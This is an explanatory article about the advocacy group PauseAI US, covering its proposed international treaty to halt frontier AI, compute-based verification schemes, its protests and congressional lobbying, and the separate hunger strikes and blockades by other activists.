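# PauseAI US and protest against frontier AI development

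## What PauseAI US is and the treaty it wants

PauseAI US is an American nonprofit that campaigns for an international treaty to halt frontier AI development until it is safe to proceed. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Holly Elmore, an evolutionary biologist by training, founded the group and directs it. She worries most about extinction risk, the possibility that AI beyond human control kills everyone, though PauseAI US (2024) says its supporters also include artists worried about copyright, actors protecting their digital likenesses, and climate activists.

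The idea of a pause became widely known in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter. It asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. Thousands of people signed, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell and the businessman Elon Musk. The laboratories did not stop. That May, Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht to press governments for a halt. This international organisation, known in the movement as PauseAI Global, is separate from PauseAI US.

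### Elmore and her organisation

Elmore earned her doctorate at Harvard and spent years there as an organiser in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. She then studied wild animal welfare at the think tank Rethink Priorities. She has never done technical work on AI. In an interview for WXXI's *The movement to head off an AI catastrophe* (2026), she said she changed course because of the release of ChatGPT in 2022. As she understood it, OpenAI had got from GPT-2 to GPT-3 just by putting more computing power into the same process. She reasoned that more computing power would therefore make AI more capable, and that once AI could help to build AI, progress might become too fast for any regulator to keep up. The open letter settled what she would do about it. In the Future of Life Institute's short profile *Holly Elmore*, she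 wrote that after the letter she saw an approach "that wasn't being tried".

She organised two protests in 2023 and was by then running the American side of the movement, according to The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*. The organisation's founding date is not entirely clear, and Foom Magazine's *The moral critic of the AI industry* gives it as "2023/2024".

PauseAI US is a 501(c)(3), the American tax category for charities, which may lobby only within limits. Those limits are one reason it is a separate legal entity. PauseAI US told a donor in late 2024 that a group lobbying in the United States has to keep closely to American law, and that lobbying mostly happens within national borders. Elmore also wanted to run the group differently, with paid staff directing volunteers towards protests and lobbying, whereas PauseAI Global then had no full-time employees and a larger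 online community. PauseAI Global now describes PauseAI US as "a distinct entity with a different leadership team and approach", and in 2026 it publicly disowned that leadership.

In late 2024 PauseAI US had three full-time employees: Elmore; a director of operations; and Felix De Simone, an organising director in Washington. It budgeted $260,000 a year for salaries and roughly $35,000 for everything else. That autumn it nearly ran out of money after the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a large donor in AI safety, gave it nothing in its main round. An appeal brought in about $100,000, including $90,000 from one supporter who gave a single bitcoin. On 12 May 2026 the Future of Life Institute, which was behind the 2023 letter, listed a $200,000 grant in *PauseAI US* (2026) to raise public awareness and build community engagement. That is about two-thirds of the group's planned annual spending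 in 2024. Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, called grassroots groups "very underfunded" compared with the rest of the field.

Elmore counted 35 local groups in March 2026. PauseAI US reports on its fundraising page that over 50 have been founded, across 25 states. The higher figure may reflect growth since March or include groups that no longer meet.

### What would stop, and what would start it again

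In its summary of the proposal, PauseAI US asks for government regulation of the chips that train and run the most powerful AI, a pause on training runs above a threshold of computing power, and international cooperation so that no company or country builds unsafe AI. Systems below the threshold would stay in use. The summary gives no figure for the threshold. In the meantime, PauseAI US also supports federal and state safeguards on frontier AI. It expects most of its effect to come from making such moderate measures easier to pass, whether or not anyone signs a treaty.

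The pause has no fixed length. Elmore told WXXI that training should resume only once there was a scientific consensus that the next step could be taken safely, and democratic agreement to the risk and to what the technology would do to the world. She cited CERN, the European physics laboratory, where physicists once had to consider whether an experiment could create a black hole. As she recalled, they got the probability down to about 10⁻²⁶, and she would like that level of certainty about AI. She also said that such assurance might prove impossible, in which case "we shouldn't go ahead", so the pause could become permanent.

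PauseAI Global has published a more detailed plan. In the October 2024 version, PauseAI (2024) asked for a treaty signed by every member of the United Nations and for an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. The agency would approve large training runs and the release of new models. Developers could train general AI more powerful than GPT-4 only if they could guarantee its safety, so the ban would be permanent if nobody ever learned how to make such AI safe. A model would count as more powerful if it had more than a trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), used more than 10²⁵ operations in training, or was expected to exceed GPT-4's capabilities. Narrow systems, such as software that reads cancer scans, would be exempt. PauseAI US (2024) referred its own readers to this proposal for "concrete steps", but Elmore has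 since said that her group is "not married to any particular language" and would leave the terms to negotiators.

### How governments could check a halt

Governments that distrust one another would want proof that the others had stopped. Both PauseAI organisations look to hardware for that proof. Frontier training needs thousands of specialised chips, and very few companies can make them. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), including Meindertsma, used this fact to design a "Compute Pause Button", a scheme to prevent dangerous training by restricting access to computing power.

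The most detailed version of such a treaty comes from a separate nonprofit, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds human ability in nearly every field. MIRI's draft, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), would have the United States and China lead a coalition with its own inspectors. The coalition would locate existing chips, track every new one from the factory, and monitor how they are used.

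New chips would be relatively easy to track because few companies make them. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates them, and the Dutch company ASML builds key machines that TSMC needs. Scher (2025) cautiously estimated in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that about three factories produce all the processor dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating. Inspectors at those factories could record what leaves.

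For chips already in use, each country would have 120 days to move every cluster above a certain size into declared sites, and would then update its register at least every 90 days. Inspectors would have to tell training from inference, which is the ordinary running of a finished model. They could cap the bandwidth between groups of chips. This would make large training runs hopelessly slow, because the groups must constantly exchange updates to the model, but it would barely affect inference, which needs little communication between chips. Inspectors could also have owners log their workloads, then repeat a sample elsewhere and compare the results. Scher called this research early-stage, and better methods of training across scattered sites would weaken the bandwidth cap. Chips that report on their own use would work better, but Scher and colleagues expect these to take two to five years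 to develop, and until then people would have to inspect the sites in person.

The treaty would limit training by the number of operations used. Training above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Below 10²², developers wouldn't need approval. Anyone could keep up to 16 H100s (a widely used Nvidia AI chip), or the equivalent, without monitoring. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals.

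The largest cluster a cheat could use without being monitored has sixteen H100s. Each H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at the coarser 8-bit precision, so the cluster's theoretical maximum at 8 bits is about 3.2 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. Scher and colleagues assume that a real run achieves half of that, or 1.6 × 10¹⁶. At this rate the cluster would take about 7.3 days to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach the banned size of 10²⁴.

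### Hidden training and better algorithms

Critics doubt that inspectors would find a secret project. Elmore answers that data centres are visible from space and "you can't hide them". She is right about the biggest sites. Scher and colleagues think that sites with 100,000 H100s are easy to find and that intelligence services could probably locate those with 10,000. They call the prospects unclear for sites with 1,000, and say sites with fewer than 100 would be quite difficult to find.

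That gap matters because training time falls in proportion to the number of chips. On the assumptions above, 100 hidden H100s would reach the banned size in about four months, and 1,000 in twelve days. Satellites are little help in this range, so governments would have to rely on sales records, compulsory registration, whistleblowers, and inspections that one country can demand of another. Scher conceded that the outcome is uncertain for smaller data centres.

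The cheat's gain would be less alarming, at least at first. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Five weeks on 1,000 hidden chips would produce a model of roughly that scale, which anyone can already download. The danger comes when the same number of operations can train a more capable model.

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the 16-chip cluster could match today's two-year run in about 12 weeks two years from now, and in nine days four years from now. The nine-day run would need only about 1.2 × 10²² operations, barely enough to require approval. A single invention can reduce the computing needed even faster. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut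 it by a factor of 7.2. A limit on computing power alone would therefore become ineffective within a few years.

The MIRI draft deals with this by also banning research towards more capable general AI and by letting officials lower the thresholds. PauseAI suggests milder long-term limits on publishing efficient training methods and perhaps on advances in hardware. The three-point summary from PauseAI US doesn't mention research, which is a gap if the halt is to last more than a few years.

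A research ban is also the hardest part to police. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, so interviews and whistleblowers might be enough, but Scher himself called verification of the ban a weak point of the plan. *AI pause will likely backfire*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that institutions strong enough to enforce a global pause would raise the risk of permanent tyranny. Scher and colleagues accept that governments could abuse the powers they propose, but argue that the present course would lead to a worse concentration of power, with perhaps one to ten people controlling superintelligence.

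Another objection is that it is too late for a treaty. *The Perils of Pausing AI*, a 2026 Washington Free Beacon article, points to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, and which could serve as the base for automated hacking systems. No treaty can recall these models, and the MIRI draft does not try to. It caps further training of existing models at 10²³ operations, so people could still use the released models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues warn, however, that if developers have already trained a model able to automate much of AI research, controls on training are no longer enough and governments would have to supervise the running of models too. They wrote that in November 2025, and the systems in use have advanced considerably since then.

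### China, and why not stop alone

Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, has said he would favour a complete pause if the United States had no adversaries. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has argued that if every American company stopped, China would win. Elmore answers that the treaty she wants would have to include China. Much of the public argument misses this. The blogger Scott Alexander mocked the confusion in Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI*, a dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a mutual agreement and an opponent keeps arguing against a unilateral pause.

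China might not sign such a treaty. De Simone argued in 2024 that a halt is in every government's own interest, because superintelligence is a "doomsday device" that is useless as a weapon and every government loses no matter who builds it. That argument can persuade only governments that believe this, and Scher and colleagues write that in mid-2025 neither Washington nor Beijing was worried enough to agree to a halt. *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t*, a 2026 commentary from the Australian Institute of International Affairs, goes further and doubts that the world still has the political capacity for a coordinated stop. The article in the Washington Free Beacon questions the nuclear precedent Elmore relies on, crediting American security guarantees more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty with keeping allies from building bombs. North Korea and Pakistan still built nuclear weapons.

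Even willing governments would have details to settle. The policy analyst Dean Ball raised several in questions reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *A bilateral AI pause?* (2026). He asked what measurable condition would end the pause, who would decide that it had been met, and whether Washington would have to stop investors from paying for chip factories in third countries or take away AI researchers' passports. Under the MIRI draft, both powers must agree to any lasting change in the rules, so the restrictions stay if one thinks AI is safe and the other does not. The draft is less specific about what would justify a change. Scher and colleagues suggest a years-long record of solved safety problems and an established consensus on methods, but leave the exact conditions open. Elmore's two conditions are no easier to measure.

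If the United States stopped first, without waiting for a treaty, Scher and colleagues estimate that it would take about six months for the nearest Chinese company to catch up. A deal between the two countries that could not be enforced elsewhere might gain a couple of years. Because others could catch up, PauseAI Global writes in its *Theory of Change* that it expects no single company or country to give up its advantage. Its proposal nevertheless says that individual countries, above all the United States, can and should pause now.

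Elmore thinks China depends more on American AI than these estimates imply. She told WXXI that Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones, a technique called distillation, and likened them to a water-skier who can never overtake the boat. If she is right, an American halt would slow both countries. But her comparison explains only how Chinese companies keep up, not how far they could get without American models. She regards domestic measures as partial in any case. She said the proposal by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez to stop new data centres could be "a good stopgap" but was not a total solution.

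### What the public wants

PauseAI US describes its members as belonging to "the 70% of Americans who want to Pause AI", but doesn't give the poll question or date behind the figure. In October 2024, PauseAI put American support for a pause at 64% to 69%, based on polls that are now more than two years old.

The 2026 surveys measure opinions about AI's speed and effects rather than support for a pause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) found that 64% of American adults chose "too fast" and 8% "too slowly", with majorities of both parties choosing "too fast". In March the host of Elmore's WXXI interview cited a Pew survey in which only 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on society. People who think AI is moving too fast may want stricter testing, slower releases, or companies held liable for harm. Their answer doesn't show whether they would accept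 a halt of unknown length, or still want one if China carried on. The 64% therefore shouldn't be treated as support for a pause, even though it is similar to the older pause figures.

These numbers also don't measure how much people care. In November, Wiblin wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* (2026) that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia think AI is advancing dangerously fast, but that the issue "isn't yet extremely important to them".

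## How PauseAI US protests and lobbies Congress

PauseAI US tries to turn this widespread but mild concern into pressure on lawmakers. Its staff recruit volunteers and train some of them to lead local groups, which hold protests, collect signatures and arrange meetings between constituents and their congressional offices. Staff teach the volunteers what to ask for and tell them to keep contacting the office afterwards. This is grassroots lobbying, which is done by ordinary constituents rather than paid lobbyists.

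PauseAI US aims to shift the Overton window, the range of policies that the public and politicians regard as acceptable to discuss. It writes that most Americans have never heard that a pause is possible. It therefore opens with its largest demand, in public and in private, and expects a treaty to sound less outlandish each time people hear of it. Strong regulation would then look moderate. In *Thoughts on my relationship to EA*, an essay on her break with effective altruism, Elmore complains that critics treat a pause as all or nothing. She calls it "a strategy that works at all doses". She also rejects the advice to wait until an AI accident frightens the public. She told The Inside View in early 2024 that lasting movements rarely arise spontaneously, so somebody has to build the network beforehand.

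PauseAI US requires its volunteers to obey the law. Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that Elmore had expelled Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who wanted to use civil disobedience and went on to found Stop AI. Elmore also told Goldman that her group vets volunteers and tightly controls its messaging so that nobody associates the group with extreme views.

### Protests at OpenAI

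Elmore deliberately began with small protests. At the first, in 2023, 25 people gathered at Meta's building in San Francisco to oppose the company's open release of its language models. The second, in a San Francisco park, was one of seven held around the world before a British summit on AI safety, and it got less press than she had hoped. She concluded that journalists could more easily follow a complaint against a particular company, which was partly why she chose to protest against OpenAI next.

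On 12 February 2024, dozens of people gathered outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters as employees left work, according to VentureBeat's *Protesters gather outside OpenAI office opposing military AI and AGI*. Elmore organised the protest with Kirchner, who led a group called No AGI at the time. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that could do any intellectual task a person can. Unlike Elmore, No AGI opposed building it even if it could be made safe. The protesters urged OpenAI's engineers to quit and demanded that the company stop developing AGI and take no military clients.

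The military demand was what Elmore calls a "small ask", a request that is tied to the news and made alongside the constant "big ask" of a pause. In January OpenAI had deleted a ban on "military and warfare" uses from its usage policy. A week later, TIME reported that the company would take on the Pentagon as a client.

Elmore wrote the press release weeks before the protest and mistakenly called OpenAI's usage policy its "charter", a separate document that states the company's mission and principles. This implied that OpenAI had broken a founding commitment. When Elmore noticed, she corrected the materials she could find, added a note to the event description admitting the error, and told protesters in their group chat. She kept the demand because she objected to military work whichever document OpenAI had changed.

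Mikhail Samin, who attended, thought the correction missed the main problem. In *An EA used deceptive messaging to advance her project* (2024; "EA" stands for effective altruist), he argued that readers would still think OpenAI was helping with weapons. The work OpenAI had announced was open-source cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and talks about preventing suicide among veterans. Its policy still banned using its services to develop weapons. The policy covered only publicly available services, so even the old wording wouldn't have prevented a separate contract with the Pentagon. Samin wrote that three or four pro-Palestinian activists came because of the announcement and might have stayed away if they had known what the work was.

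Samin had warned Elmore in late January that her wording could mislead people. She replied under his post that she hadn't expected readers to assume the work involved combat, and that she and her proofreaders were too immersed in the subject to see the problem. She denied being deceitful, but Samin stood by the accusation. Samin was right about the omission, whatever Elmore's intent. Someone can reasonably oppose any military contract, but the description left out the fact most likely to change a reader's mind, which she could have included in one sentence. Elmore decided afterwards that her first employee would check all communications.

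The next protest, on the morning of 13 May 2024, was smaller. About a dozen people stood outside OpenAI with signs that again asked its staff to quit, according to KQED's *As OpenAI Unveils Big Update, Protesters Call for Pause*. They wanted a pause on models more powerful than ChatGPT. They also hoped that governments meeting in Seoul the following week would establish that companies may not decide on their own to release ever more advanced AI. The protest coincided with others, in thirteen countries in total, according to TIME's *Why Protesters Around the World Are Demanding a Pause on AI Development* (2024). KQED attributed the San Francisco protest to "PauseAI" and quoted Meindertsma, so it is unclear how much of it PauseAI US organised.

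PauseAI US's protests at AI companies in 2025 and 2026 are poorly documented. *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a news report from November 2025, says people affiliated with "Pause AI" were among those who had demonstrated outside OpenAI and Anthropic over the previous couple of years. The best-documented recent protest by PauseAI US was outside Congress.

### PauseCon in Washington

From 11 to 14 April 2026, PauseAI US held PauseCon, its first national conference on grassroots lobbying. Volunteers from 18 states met with congressional offices, and Felix De Simone, the organising director, arranged meetings for at least sixty people. If an office had not offered an appointment, volunteers dropped in to leave material and get the name of someone to contact later.

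Before the meetings, local organisers compared tactics. One had approached people queuing at a music festival. Another described a petition table where passers-by asked whether it was for or against AI, and many signed as soon as they heard "against". Signatures collected this way are stronger evidence of dislike of AI than of support for a treaty.

On 13 April the volunteers rallied on the Capitol's west lawn, with a permit from the Capitol Police. De Simone put attendance at close to 100 in *A future worth fighting for*. In his speech he asked listeners to imagine NASA launching crews on rockets that it couldn't steer and that had a 20% chance of blowing up. He said AI companies were doing the same with the whole planet on board. One participant, a MIRI employee attending in a personal capacity, noticed little interest from outsiders but thought the rally strengthened the volunteers' sense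 of belonging to a movement. Meanwhile, Elmore was taking reporters' questions about an attempted firebombing of OpenAI chief Sam Altman's home three days earlier.

The lobbying workshop gave volunteers three requests, in this order:

1. Support a global treaty to halt frontier AI development.
2. Speak publicly about the risk of extinction from AI.
3. As a compromise, back the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat.

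Volunteers were also prepared to answer likely objections to a treaty. They could point out that China has publicly said it doesn't want to lose control of AI, that the United States and the Soviet Union made arms agreements during the Cold War, and that inspectors could track chips.

Volunteers also asked members of the foreign affairs and China committees to hold a hearing on extinction risk and a possible treaty, and members of the commerce committees to hold one on extinction risk and domestic regulation. They were also to ask senators on the Commerce Committee, where the Evaluation Act had stalled, for a vote on the bill by the full Senate.

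Connor Leahy, an AI researcher and entrepreneur who was a guest speaker, recommended saying "multilateral agreement" instead of "treaty", because a treaty in the American legal sense needs Senate approval. The MIRI employee thought this was good advice for a policy expert but unnecessary for a constituent, and noted that "treaty" fits on a sign. Leahy also recalled a hostile staffer asking whether he was one of the idiots who wanted China to win. He answered that it would obviously be dumb for the US to stop alone and that the US and China should negotiate as in the Cold War, which apparently made the staffer pause.

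The MIRI employee's meetings show how little a volunteer can learn from one visit. Nobody was free at Senator Cory Booker's office, so the group left with a contact. Representative Veronica Escobar had planned to attend her meeting, but a vote delayed her and she only came in to say hello. Elsewhere, staffers asked sensible questions, including how soon dangerous AI might arrive and whether PauseAI US worked with the AI companies, which it doesn't. The employee thought the meetings had gone fairly well, but admitted that staffers are hard to read and that part of their job is to make visitors feel heard. The employee visited only Democrats' offices, and Democrats had little power over the agenda of Republican-controlled committees. The clearest gain was that one New Jersey office suggested at least two others to approach.

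### How much a charity may lobby

US tax law helps to explain why PauseAI US asks for these things and relies on volunteers. A 501(c)(3) charity may not make lobbying a "substantial part" of its activities, a standard without a fixed figure. It can instead choose a spending test, which allows it to spend on lobbying up to 20% of the first $500,000 it spends on its charitable purpose each year, and a smaller share of anything above that. At most a quarter of this allowance can go towards urging the general public to contact lawmakers, which is the narrower meaning of "grassroots lobbying" in tax law. A charity that exceeds these limits pays a tax on the excess, and can lose its tax exemption if it overspends heavily over several years. No 501(c)(3) charity may support or oppose political candidates.

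Elmore's essay projected an annual budget of $440,000. If PauseAI US uses the spending test and the whole budget counts towards it, the group can spend up to $88,000 a year on lobbying, including up to $22,000 on appeals to the general public. Staff time spent preparing volunteers to lobby counts towards the limit, but the volunteers' unpaid time doesn't. Meetings held by sixty volunteer constituents in Washington therefore use far less of the allowance than the same number of meetings held by paid lobbyists.

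The limits apply only to attempts to influence legislation. The tax rules treat a treaty as legislation once the president's representatives start to negotiate it, so a general call for a treaty may not count as lobbying. Asking a member of Congress to talk about extinction risk does not count. Endorsing the Evaluation Act does, but PauseAI US considers the bill worth part of its limited lobbying budget.

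### The Evaluation Act

Hawley introduced the bill on 29 September 2025. It would set up a testing programme at the Department of Energy and require developers to give the government information about their advanced AI systems before deploying them. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025) welcomes it as a foundation for later regulation but notes a handful of small problems. Some people at PauseCon thought the bill was meant mainly to send a message, while others considered it solid transparency regulation. It falls far short of a pause because it would not stop anyone from training a larger model.

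In June 2026 the bill was still with the Senate Commerce Committee, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed two cosponsors. One of them, Blumenthal, had backed it from the start, so at most one could have joined because of the PauseCon meetings two months earlier. If the bill doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and someone will have to reintroduce it.

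### The fight over state laws

In May 2025 House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into a large budget bill. Such a ban is called preemption because federal law would override state law. PauseAI US (2025) asked supporters to submit comments to the House committee considering the bill and to call their senators. It wanted senators to invoke the Byrd Rule, which lets them remove provisions that have little to do with the budget.

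On 1 July, the Senate voted 99 to 1 for an amendment that removed the ban. PauseAI US says on its fundraising page that its supporters contributed 500 calls to this result, an average of five per senator if every call went to the Senate. The true number may be higher, because the group relied on callers to report their calls through an online form. (It tried to raise $10,000 for software that would count them automatically, and had $6,375 from nine supporters.) The calls may have added to the pressure, but they are very unlikely to have decided the outcome, given the margin and the opposition to the ban from governors and state attorneys general in both parties.

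The victory was also incomplete. Supporters of preemption tried again that autumn through the annual defence bill, as AI Now Institute's *Fight Against Attempts to Block States from Regulating AI* describes. Congress left preemption out of that bill too, but in December President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026) reports that states have nevertheless continued to write their own rules. One of the state laws PauseAI US supported was New York's RAISE Act, which requires the largest developers to have a safety plan. In June 2025 the group asked New Yorkers to call Governor Kathy Hochul about it, and she signed an amended version that December.

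### The Sanders bill

On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill much closer to what PauseAI US wants. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. The bill would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had rules and a process for reviewing models, and direct the government to seek international agreements.

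The ban could cover more AI than its name suggests, because *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence to include AI that merely matches human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks". OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and the company's president said that it might qualify as AGI. A court might have to decide whether the ban covered models already on sale. The pause is weaker than the one Elmore describes, because it would end when the regulator was ready, even without a scientific consensus that the next step was safe.

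PauseAI US doesn't appear to have published a position on the bill. A Resistbot petition, *Ban Artificial Superintelligence and Pause Advanced AI Development!*, asked senators to cosponsor the bill and had 645 signatures, but a private individual started the petition. Resistbot's parent organisation is a 501(c)(4), a type of nonprofit that can lobby without the limits placed on charities but cannot offer donors a tax deduction.

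It is unclear whether the bill has been formally introduced. MeriTalk reported that Sanders introduced it on 3 September, but his office called it "forthcoming" in a press release that day, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. It had not become law by early December, and it too will lapse in January unless Congress acts.

### Has the group changed a legislator's mind?

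PauseAI US reports 194 meetings with lawmakers and more than 5,000 calls and emails. These figures measure how active its supporters are. Showing influence would require at least one lawmaker who took a new position after hearing from supporters, and some reason to think the supporters caused it. The closest example came from PauseCon, where a local organiser said he had contacted his representative's office for weeks until it got "on board". Readers can't check this account without knowing who the representative was and what the office agreed to do.

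Lawmakers who have spoken out tend to give other reasons. Sanders said the leaders of AI companies acknowledge that they are losing control of their technology. In November 2026 a congresswoman quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow as Meta Chief Warns* (2026) asked how many more of the companies' own engineers and scientists would have to warn Congress before it regulated the companies. LaCasse linked the new proposals from both parties to recent cyber incidents and fears that developers were losing control of their models. No public statement or vote can yet be traced to PauseAI US, though politicians don't always name everyone who influenced them, and constituents may have made it easier for some to speak.

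This is harder to settle because, under the group's theory, almost any new safety law could count as evidence that the Overton window had moved. One commenter on Elmore's essay asked how the group tracked its gains and what they had cost. PauseAI US could begin to answer by keeping a dated record of what each office said and did before and after a visit, especially if it compared those offices with similar ones its volunteers had not visited.

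## Hunger strikes, blockades and marches by other activists

While PauseAI US lobbied Congress, other activists confronted the AI companies directly, and some risked their health or broke the law. None of them acted for PauseAI US, though two had once belonged to the wider PauseAI movement.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

Guido Reichstadter, a 45-year-old who used to run a jewellery business in Florida, began a hunger strike after a meal on 31 August 2025. The next day he set up a folding chair outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He took only water, vitamins and electrolytes, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Hunger strikers in SF and London*. On the first or second day (reports differ) he delivered a letter asking to meet Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In 2022 he had gone 14 days without food to press the mayor of Miami-Dade County to declare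 a climate emergency.

Around 6 September, Denys Sheremet and Michaël Trazzi, a former AI researcher, began fasting outside Google DeepMind's offices in London. Trazzi said he was there in support of Reichstadter. Trazzi fasted for about six days, and announced on 11 September that he had fainted and that two doctors had advised him to stop. Sheremet was still fasting two days later, when he and Reichstadter encouraged each other over a video call. It is unclear when Sheremet stopped.

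Reichstadter fasted for 30 days, until about the end of September. He said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down", according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Amodei never answered him, and Anthropic had made no public comment by mid-September. In London, Demis Hassabis, who then ran DeepMind, did not make the promise Trazzi wanted.

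### What the strikers asked for

Reichstadter wanted Anthropic to stop developing dangerous AI and to use its resources to end the global race through international negotiations. Failing that, he wanted Amodei to explain in person what gave him the right to risk other people's lives. "My goal is to either stop work, or receive an explanation," he told Wilkins, in *Anti-AGI Protester Now on Day Nine of Hunger Strike*. Trazzi wanted only a public statement from Hassabis that DeepMind would halt frontier model development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same.

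The conditional promise Trazzi sought is much easier to give than a promise to stop alone. A company that stops alone loses customers, investors and staff to its rivals, and hardly reduces the danger because they carry on. Under the conditional promise, it gives up nothing until every competitor has agreed, and by then nobody can overtake it. Each promise also weakens the next company's excuse for refusing. But a single refusal releases everyone, so an executive can make the promise while confident that he'll never have to keep it. Trazzi's wording also left open whether Chinese developers counted as major companies and who would check that they had stopped.

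Reichstadter's fallback request, a conversation, would have cost Anthropic almost no money. But granting a meeting to one hunger striker gives others a reason to go on hunger strike too.

Hassabis came close to Trazzi's position four months later. At Davos in January 2026 an interviewer asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big AI companies were willing, and he answered "I think so", according to a newsletter quoted in New Savanna's *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026). Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight* reported that in July he proposed that developers show new models to an American standards body 30 days before launch, so that companies could coordinate a slowdown if major risks were found. That month 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international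 effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI development. The signatories argued that competition pressures every company and country not to slow down alone, which is much the same reason for acting together that Trazzi's demand implies.

On 12 September 2026, a year and a day after Trazzi ended his fast, Amodei published an essay arguing that the industry must pace its work. Elon Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Amodei wrote that democracies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed, and he did not propose a halt. His one immediate commitment was to give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access to Anthropic, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

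On 6 December, Amodei wrote that the American industry should pause only as part of a global move that included China, and that the chances of this were "very low", "but we should try", according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) described the condition as a verifiable global freeze. This is the closest any of these executives has come to Trazzi's demand, and it settles the questions about China and verification that Trazzi left open. It is also harder to satisfy, because it depends on the Chinese government as well as rival companies. Neither Amodei nor Hassabis has promised in these statements that his own company will stop as soon as its rivals agree.

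Trazzi considers the London fast a success. He later released a 22-minute documentary about it, and he cites coverage by The Verge, The Telegraph and Sky News and support from employees inside DeepMind. Mikhail Samin, who had criticised Elmore's 2024 protest at OpenAI, was sceptical of the hunger strike at the time. The sceptics have the stronger case so far. The fasts drew publicity, but neither of the strikers' demands was met, and the executives had other reasons to change their tone a year later. By September 2026 an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning about AI, and elections were weeks away. Hassabis also said at Davos that it had always been his "dream" for the developers to collaborate as AGI approached, so he might have given the same answer if nobody had fasted. Support from DeepMind's staff would matter more if it had led them to press their managers, but Trazzi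 has named no change in the company's policy.

Hunger strikes can also spread. Reichstadter's strike inspired Trazzi to start his own within a week, and Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, a 71-year-old who joined Reichstadter outside Anthropic, said she might start one herself.

### Stop AI and the blockades of OpenAI

Reichstadter was already facing criminal charges when he began his fast. In 2024 he and Sam Kirchner, a former electrical engineering technician from Seattle, had founded Stop AI, which wants a permanent international ban on AGI. Both had been involved in PauseAI until Elmore expelled them for favouring nonviolent civil disobedience. "I kicked them out," she told Goldman. In Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, PauseAI gives the same reason for the split. PauseAI US says it has not worked with Stop AI since that group began.

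Stop AI is a small group. Most of its members once shared a house in West Oakland, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. It has been hostile to people who share its fears. In February 2025 one of its protesters climbed on stage at an effective altruism conference and called the chair of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust a murderer. The trust helps choose Anthropic's board.

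From October 2024 to February 2025 members repeatedly blocked the doors of OpenAI's offices. In the best-documented blockade, on 22 February 2025, Reichstadter locked the handles of the front doors together with a steel chain, and he and others sat down in front. OpenAI called the police, who told the protesters they could carry on if they moved a few feet to the public pavement. They refused, and officers detained several of them and cut the chain. It was a Saturday and the offices were closed, so the blockade can't have interrupted much work.

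Prosecutors charged Reichstadter, Kirchner and Wynd Kaufmyn, who had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. The defendants admitted blocking the doors and wanted a trial to publicise their cause. In November 2025 an investigator from the Public Defender's Office served Altman with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre. The office told Futurism that its investigators had first tried several times to reach him through OpenAI's headquarters and website. A court threw out the subpoena in December. That month police arrested Reichstadter outside OpenAI again, for allegedly breaching a judge's order to stay away.

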